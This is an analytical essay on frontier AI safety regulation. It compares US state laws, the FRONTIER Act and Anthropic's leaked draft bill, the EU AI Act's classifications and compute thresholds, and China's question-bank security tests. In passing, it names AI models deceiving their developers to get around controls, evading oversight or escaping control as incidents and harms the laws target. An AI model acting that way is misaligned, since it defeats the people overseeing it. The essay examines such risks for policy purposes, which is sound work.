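Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law, but three states have. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and New York's signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Only California's law already applies. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, except that the Illinois duties on company frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*).

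The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose what its own risk assessments found. None of the three states has written a test that a model must pass. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it may comply more easily than one that publishes an ambitious framework and falls short of it.

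AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The argument is reasonable for a state that employs few people who could design a test for biological or cyber risks. But mandated transparency leaves most decisions about testing to the company, including which procedure to use and what result is good enough to release the model. The state's role is to penalize the company if it doesn't do what it said it would.

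Illinois goes further and will require large developers to have an independent audit each year. No other American jurisdiction imposes this duty on AI labs, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has met its own standards, so a company could pass even if those standards are too lax. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it disappeared during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The industry also lobbied fiercely in Illinois, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part.

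When something goes wrong, the company has to tell a different office in each state. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* lists them:

- In California, critical safety incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.
- In New York, they go within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator.
- In Illinois, they go to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and to the attorney general.

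These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York also require the company to alert law enforcement or a public safety agency within 24 hours.

An emergency office is used to receiving urgent reports and passing them on, and a financial regulator is used to examining companies over many years. Neither is an obvious place to find people who can judge the quality of a hacking evaluation. This matters less because the offices mostly have to receive documents under these laws, rather than judge test results. The state offices can't order a developer to run a particular test before release or block a model's release under these laws because they dislike the result.

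### Who could block a model under the federal bills

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most developed of those on frontier safety is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the House in July with four co-sponsors.

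Under the bill, Congress would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government, to examine how they manage catastrophic risk. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules. Assessors would propose benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence, and the Under Secretary would decide whether these are adequate.

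The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) expressly tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments and to review the rules on company frameworks at least once a year. This explicit wording matters because, since *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A judge would have little reason to ask whether Congress meant to delegate those jobs. The Under Secretary has less power over which developers the law covers, and may raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them. If a better training method made smaller models dangerous, officials would need Congress to lower the thresholds.

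Under this bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but developers would not need permission before each release. An imminent catastrophic risk is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model would have to help with certain weapons, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

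The order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The provisional order lapses after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can continue only if the Secretary makes a fresh finding.
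3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

Anthropic's draft bill, which the company circulated confidentially until Politico published it on 16 October 2026, reverses the order of events. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case before it could block anything. The harm thresholds are nearly the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the draft's thresholds mirror California's. The two bills differ much more in who makes the first decision, although news coverage concentrated on the thresholds.

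If an evaluator discovered that a model already on sale gives real help with making a pathogen, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both allow the evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could then suspend the model and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to build their own case and wait for a judge. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public.

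Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collected the critics' objections. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objected that evaluators could certify themselves, and predicted they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stricter rules would need another act of Congress.

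The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois. It would not affect child-safety or civil-rights laws. The FRONTIER Act does much the same, but the draft's wording would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to restrict a frontier model than it is today.

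A company spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Even Hashim liked parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security and on the risks of AI systems that automate AI research.

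There is also a serious argument for going to court first, because an official could abuse the power to suspend a company's main product by using it against a firm that had annoyed the president. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted, although he doesn't think this excuses it. The FRONTIER Act's time limits, hearing and burden of proof on the Secretary already give some protection against abuse. A wrongly accused developer would still be without its product for the first few weeks, whereas under Anthropic's draft the public would be exposed to a dangerous model while a judge considers the evidence. Since both bills deal only with imminent risks of mass casualties or enormous damage, the case for acting first seems stronger, provided that the court review is quick.

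Neither text is close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then, though its sponsors can introduce it again. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the next Congress to want heavier regulation, but any bill will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

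### Whether federal law should override the states

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. A president can't preempt state laws by executive order alone, so the Trump administration has challenged them in court. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's AI Act, a law about discrimination by systems such as hiring tools. The Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court order blocked it three days after that (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Because Colorado agreed so quickly, we can learn little from the case about how the legal arguments would fare against a state that contested them.

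Supporters of preemption mainly worry about the cost of following many sets of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a comment on Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI, calls a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The economist Patrick McLaughlin, interviewed in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), compares the states to the tollbooths that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. States have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 of them, by the GW Regulatory Studies Center's count.

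The comparison is weaker for frontier safety, because those totals cover AI bills in general and only three states have passed comprehensive safety laws for frontier developers. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, and calls the approach "reverse federalism". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, also found that the convergence mattered more than the differences. A developer has to send reports to three offices on different timetables, but it can probably use one framework and one set of tests for all of them.

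Thierer raises a different objection in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. He told Congress that one or two large states can effectively set policy for the whole country, because companies will follow the strictest rule everywhere. This fits badly with the complaint about fifty tollbooths, since companies that all follow California's rule have only one rule to follow. But it is a fair objection on democratic grounds, because people in Ohio had no vote for the California legislators who decided what an AI company must disclose about a model that Ohioans also use. Catastrophic risks also cross state borders, which is a good reason for the federal government to handle them.

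Opponents of preemption usually don't deny any of this, but they ask what the federal law would put in place of the state laws. A discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years any state rule "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, is narrower and overrides state duties only on subjects that it regulates itself. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the companies' reports and help enforce the law. New York City's rules on hiring software should survive because they apply to the employers that use it.

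Anthropic argued in June that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The company's critics say its own draft falls short of that standard. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that if Congress is going to override state safety laws, "the least you can do" is create a federal system that can evolve. This is the strongest argument against a weak federal law. States added a new duty with each statute they passed, and Illinois required outside audits within a year of California's first statute. A federal law that blocks state laws and gives no agency the power to update the rules would freeze the requirements at whatever Congress could agree on in one year.

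### Who can compel a test, by country

Medical-device regulators in all seven jurisdictions below can demand evidence about software that reads medical scans, so the table omits such software and covers AI systems more generally. The entries for places outside the United States describe laws and plans from January 2026 or earlier.

| Jurisdiction | Who can compel a test before release under enacted law | Proposals and voluntary testing |
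|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal body. California makes large developers publish and follow their own plans for assessing frontier models. New York's law starts in January 2027, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028. | The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are proposals. Federal cyber testing under the June 2026 order is voluntary. |
| European Union | The AI Act requires conformity assessment of high-risk systems before sale, and evaluation of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Commission oversees the general-purpose models, with enforcement powers from August 2026. | The Act set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. |
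| United Kingdom | No body has a general power. | The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to regulate developers of the most powerful models. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement. |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration of China. Since August 2023, public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people have needed a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. | National technical standards describe how to do the assessment. |
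| South Korea | The Ministry of Science and ICT. Under a law in force since 22 January 2026, developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks and report the results. The law doesn't make the ministry approve each release. | The law encourages providers of "high-impact" AI to seek certification in advance, without requiring it. |
| Japan | No body has a general power. The AI law of 2025 lets the government investigate and give advice, but has no penalties. | The government publishes guidance on voluntary testing. |
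| Australia | No body has a general power. | In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, including testing. Its plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead. |

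## Which AI systems have to be tested

A legislature that requires a safety test has to describe the systems that need one. It can't name products, because most of them don't exist when it writes the law. Lawmakers describe a system by its intended use, the product it is part of, how capable its model is, or something easier to measure than capability, such as the amount of computation used in training or the company's revenue. Each description misses some dangerous systems and includes some harmless ones.

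### Four ways to draw the line

Software that sorts documents by topic does little harm in a library, but if an employer uses the same software to sort CVs, a mistake can keep somebody from getting a job. That is a good reason to classify systems by use. But this method depends on someone, usually the seller, saying what the software is for, and a customer can use it for something else.

Other laws require tests based on the type of product an AI system is part of. Lifts, toys and pacemakers already have safety laws and test laboratories, so lawmakers can add AI to checks that manufacturers know. The AI rule then has the same gaps as the product laws. It usually misses a chatbot that reinforces a teenager's delusions, because the chatbot isn't part of a regulated product, but it can cover a program that dims the lights in an empty lift.

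A rule based on a model's capabilities targets the danger most directly. The NSA will apply one when it decides which models are good enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models". But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. A tester who is careless, or who would rather not know, will also tend to underestimate what the model can do.

Regulators who use training computation as a proxy for danger don't have to wait for test results. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but points out that we often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it. Before training starts, a company already knows roughly how much computation it will use. The proxy fails when the amount of computation doesn't match the danger, a problem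 Maas calls governance misspecification.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act uses all four methods. Most of its testing duties for AI systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk, and a system can enter that class in two ways.

One way an AI system can be classified as high-risk under the EU's AI Act is through product-safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product.

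In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old wording risked classifying systems as high-risk when the danger didn't justify it. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance, such as a program that dims lift lights, no longer count as safety components. But a system still counts, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion.

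The same amendments removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission will instead write AI requirements into the machinery rules, so a factory robot's safety software may have to meet similar requirements under a different law.

The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page names CV-sorting software as an example. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, which the provider must assess before the system goes on sale, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

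Under the draft guidelines, whether hiring software is high-risk depends on whether it "materially influences" a decision about a person. Tools that filter, score or rank candidates typically do, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). This is much stricter than New York City's test, under which an employer can avoid the audit by giving an interview more weight than the tool's score. In the EU the same tool would almost certainly be high-risk. Leaving the final decision to a person wouldn't change that, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

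A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class if it does one of four modest jobs and doesn't materially influence the decision:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing or swaying them.
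- It prepares material for a later assessment, for instance by indexing files.

These exemptions do not apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as likely job performance. Most tools that rank job applicants therefore do not qualify for them.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for an exemption. It has to write down its reasons, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. A company with a borderline product has an incentive to decide that the product is exempt, but officials can at least use the register to see which companies have claimed an exemption.

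### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The most capable of these models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is an exception.

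The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people use it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* adds that autonomy and the ability to use tools can be decisive. This is the Act's capability method, and it is partly meant to cover models that the threshold misses.

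Providers of these models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

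Before enforcement began, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). An internal Commission note from earlier that year prioritized reviewing the threshold and put off work on the systemic-risk criteria (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). That order is a little worrying, because a better threshold won't help with a dangerous model that needed very little computation.

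### What training compute measures

There are two common ways to estimate training compute, the number of operations that go into training a model.

The first starts from the model. Training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how the weight should change. So for a standard language model:

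training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together, and then by six, gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the EU threshold. Some newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only that fraction counts in the calculation.

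The second method calculates the total from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each can do 10^15 operations a second, but in practice averages 40% of that. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or just over 10^25 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, companies can use either method, and their estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A company whose model is near the threshold therefore has some freedom to choose whether its estimate falls above or below it. Outsiders can rarely check the estimate, because most leading developers no longer publish the figures needed to calculate it.

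The larger problem is that the same amount of computation produces more capable models every year. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, and would fall below the EU threshold a few months later.

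Belfield acknowledged that several things could undermine the proxy, for example better algorithms and training spread across many sites. Another weakness became obvious in September 2024, the month he was writing, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better on hard problems when it gets more computation at run time (while someone is using it). A customer can therefore get more out of a model by paying for longer runs or by running many copies at once, without changing the figure for training computation.

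Companies now train ordinary commercial models with more than 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Better methods also let smaller models do things that once took a huge one, which is a reason to lower it. Both reasons can hold at once, in which case no single number works. The best argument for keeping a threshold is that it can serve as a simple first filter, as long as somebody also has the power to add a model that needs testing but falls below it and to exempt a harmless one above it.

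### American cut-offs and device classes

California's frontier law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^25, would be above the EU threshold and well below California's. California also limits its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions.

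The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance and is easy to check from the accounts. But a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing could train an extremely capable model and owe the state only the lighter duties, such as a short report on release. Training above the compute threshold is so expensive that the threshold already excludes almost every small company, so the revenue test mostly helps well-funded newcomers.

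American law classifies medical software by use and risk. The FDA divides medical devices into three classes:

- **Class I** covers low-risk items such as tongue depressors, and most reach the market without any FDA review.
- **Class II** covers moderate risks. The maker usually has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.
- **Class III** covers devices that support life or could do serious harm, such as pacemakers. The maker normally has to prove from scratch that the device is safe and effective.

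Software that marks possible tumours on scans is generally in class II, though the FDA put several kinds of it in class III until January 2020. The FDA classifies software by the maker's stated purpose, much as the EU does, so software that only moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's queue comes under a different regulation from software that marks the tumour, even if both contain the same model. Comparing a new device with an old one saves repeated work, but if the old device is mediocre, the new one may only have to meet a low standard.

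These schemes differ a lot in how easily officials can correct a mistake.

| Line | Who can change it, and how |
|---|---|
| EU list of product laws (Annex I) | The European Parliament and the Council, by a new law |
| EU list of high-risk uses (Annex III) | The Commission, by delegated act, within the eight areas; a new area takes a new law |
| EU exemptions from the high-risk class | The Commission, by delegated act |
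| EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and the criteria for designating other models | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California's 10^26 operations and $500 million | The state legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology from 2027 |
| FDA device classes | The FDA, by an order, after publishing a proposal and taking comments |

The Commission could raise or lower its compute threshold within months, even with time for the Parliament or the Council to veto the change, while California's officials can only recommend a change.

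### The three example systems

The scan-reading software is the easiest to classify. In the EU it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. Hiring is one of the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, and a New York City law also covers the hiring tool. The frontier model has no single intended use, so its developer's duties depend mostly on how much computation was used to train it. No developer publishes that figure for its newest model, but a leading model of 2026 is almost certainly above both the 10^25 and 10^26 operation thresholds.

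| System | Where | Provision | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan-reading software | EU | Medical Device Regulation; AI Act, Article 6(1) and Annex I, from August 2028 | Evidence of clinical performance before sale; later also tests of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Scan-reading software | United States | FDA class II | Performance tests before sale, usually in comparison with an existing device |
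| Hiring tool | EU | AI Act, Article 6(2) and Annex III, from December 2027 | Tests before sale against measures the provider has set in advance, and checks for bias in the data |
| Hiring tool | New York City | Local Law 144 | A bias audit before an employer uses the tool; nothing before the vendor sells it |
| Frontier model | EU | AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | Model evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
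| Frontier model | California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Whatever assessments the company's own framework promises, with a published summary at release |

The scan-reading software therefore faces the most specific tests, and the frontier model faces the vaguest, even though the frontier model could do far more damage than software that can harm only the patients whose scans it reads. Regulators have had decades to work out how to test medical devices, while people have been writing tests for frontier models for only a few years.

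### Hard cases

**A general model used for hiring.** Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, without the developer's knowledge. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, whether the chatbot is a high-risk system depends on how the developer presented it. If the developer advertised it as useful for nearly everything and didn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, hiring counts as an intended purpose and the chatbot is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. DLA Piper thinks this standard may be hard to meet, since many companies advertise their general tools for recruitment.

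If the developer did clearly exclude hiring, the employer has changed the system's purpose and takes over the developer's duties as provider, including testing. The employer may not know how the developer trained the model. The 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, require the developer to hand over documents and give access for testing. But that duty does not apply if the developer clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, so the same exclusion that makes the employer responsible also lets the developer refuse to help. I expect most employers in this position to run no test at all, and a regulator would have trouble finding out.

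**A small model distilled from a large one.** Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large model's outputs, and it can pass on much of the large model's skill in a narrow field. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens written by a large model takes about 10^23 operations. The AI Act also counts the computation used to generate training data, which adds about 8 × 10^23 operations if the large model uses 200 billion weights for each token. The total is still less than a tenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. The Commission could designate such a model under Annex XIII, but someone would first have to notice what the model could do. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed expressly covered some models distilled from frontier models.

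**An agent assembled from several models.** An agent is a system that takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as producing text. If a company builds one from three models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, none of them reaches the EU threshold, however capable the combination is. Classification by use works better in this case. Under the draft guidelines, several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so a company can't avoid classification by splitting its hiring tool into small parts that look harmless. But classification by use doesn't cover an agent that searches for security flaws, because Annex III has no entry for hacking.

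The AI Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act as amended. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own research may therefore not have to evaluate it under the systemic-risk rules, even though staff could misuse the model, thieves could steal it, or it could evade the company's controls. California handles this case better, because a large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks.

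### Regulating uses or regulating models

People who want to regulate uses of AI argue that harm depends on the setting. A credit-scoring program and a program that reads medical scans need different tests, and bank regulators and radiologists know what to look for. They say a model's developer can't foresee every way customers will use it, and shouldn't have to pay for tests that matter in only a few cases. They also argue that a rule covering a use such as hiring will still make sense in ten years, while a compute threshold can be out of date before anyone enforces it.

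The best reply is that the most dangerous users don't declare a use. Nobody markets software for making biological weapons, so there is no provider whose intended purpose would trigger a test and no sale at which to require one. Ordinary customers are also poorly placed to test a general model, because they can't see how the developer trained it, and thousands of them would repeat the same work.

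That reply is the main argument for regulating models. One developer can test a model once, before thousands of companies build on it. Belfield adds that training frontier models takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Testing by the developer is also early enough to be useful if someone might steal the weights or the developer plans to publish them.

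But testing a model on its own reveals little about most of the harms people encounter. A model can do well on every hacking and biology evaluation and still rank women below equally qualified men once an employer connects it to a hiring system. To find out, the tester would need that employer's applicants, instructions and pass mark. A good score could even do some harm if customers take it as a reason to skip their own checks.

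Each side is right about a different group of harms. Discrimination and missed tumours depend on where a system is used, so the law should require tests of the finished system in that setting. Help with weapons or hacking depends mainly on what the model can do, and only the developer can test for it before anyone else gets access. The EU was sensible to require both kinds of test, but its rules still leave gaps. For example, a companion chatbot built on a modest model is not a listed use and poses no systemic risk, so nobody is required to test how months of conversation affect a lonely user.

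## How a legal duty becomes a test procedure

The EU's AI Act requires scan-reading software to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. To test the software, an engineer also has to know how many scans to use, which hospitals should supply them, who decides whether a tumour was really there, and how many missed tumours are too many. Somebody has to settle these details after the legislature passes the law, and governments have given that job to very different people.

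Legislators usually leave test methods out of the law on purpose. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) found that regulators in both the EU and the United States explain why a company must evaluate its system, but not how. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", although researchers still disagree about which protocols those are. El Filali and Bedar see a good reason for leaving out the details, since evaluation methods change fast and a detailed rule would soon be out of date. But companies must then work out for themselves what the law requires, which lets them choose easy tests.

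### Three ways to write the rule

The law professor Cary Coglianese has studied this problem for more than twenty years, mostly in fields such as food safety and pollution. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguished three kinds of rule, which would look like this for scan-reading software:

- A technology-based rule prescribes the method. The firm must test its software on at least 2,000 scans from five hospitals, say, with two radiologists checking each one.
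- A performance-based rule sets the result. The software must find 90% of tumours, and the firm can choose how to get there.
- A management-based rule requires a process. The firm must list the ways its software could harm patients, plan what to do about each, check whether the plan worked, and keep records that an inspector can read.

Rules often prescribe both a test procedure and a required result. The American crash-test rule prescribes the impact and limits the injury readings from the dummy. New York City's rule on hiring software prescribes a formula but requires no particular result.

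Regulators who prescribe a method have to know which method works, and those who set a required result have to be able to measure it. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management-based rules can work well when neither is easy because firms differ a lot and outsiders have trouble monitoring what they produce.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI fits this description. They accept ordinary performance tests for narrow products, so a car's AI-assisted brakes should pass the same test as any other brakes. But people use a language model for so many things that no regulator could write a complete list of tests for it. They also discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't decide whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. Coglianese and Crum suggest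 that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is easier to say in hindsight, but a reviewer asking for more night testing is at least as likely as a regulator anticipating that exact situation and writing a test for it.

Some evidence suggests that management-based rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after regulators required food companies to plan for contamination. Researchers could judge those plans by measuring pollution and illness, but nobody can count the biological attacks that an AI company's planning prevented. Coglianese and Lazer also warned that the meaning of "good management" is often unclear, and an inspector can confirm that a plan exists much more easily than that it is good.

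### China's question banks

China has prescribed its tests in more detail than any other large jurisdiction. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, set general requirements for companies to keep illegal content out of their services and make the output accurate and reliable. They also require a security assessment for some services offered to the public, without describing how to do it. Separate technical documents support the Measures with more specific and practical requirements, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

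A national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied the procedure in February 2024. Under its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a company should carry out the assessment when it files with the regulator and submit a report of the results. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard with nearly the same numbers. It followed in April 2025 and took effect that November.

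The company starts by writing a bank of at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks listed in the standard. These risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination, leaked trade secrets and unreliable medical information. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern "socialist core values" or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose which risks the other 870 questions address. It must update the bank at least once a month.

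It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse to answer. The other contains questions it should answer, so the model can't pass by refusing to talk about China. The subjects in this second bank include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

The company then draws samples at random and compares the results with fixed limits:

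| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to the main question bank, with software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
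| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refusals |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refusals |

Suppose a company is testing a new chatbot. Its reviewers read 1,000 answers and find one of the listed risks in 80 of them, so 92% are acceptable. Its software flags 95 answers, which leaves 90.5% acceptable. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%. But it also refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 6%, and the limit is 5%. The chatbot fails this part of the assessment because the standard requires it to meet every limit.

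The engineers retrain the chatbot to be less cautious. It now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but it also answers 16 of the 300 it should refuse. It has therefore correctly refused 284, or 94.7%, and fails again by one question. The test design is sensible because a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything or answer everything.

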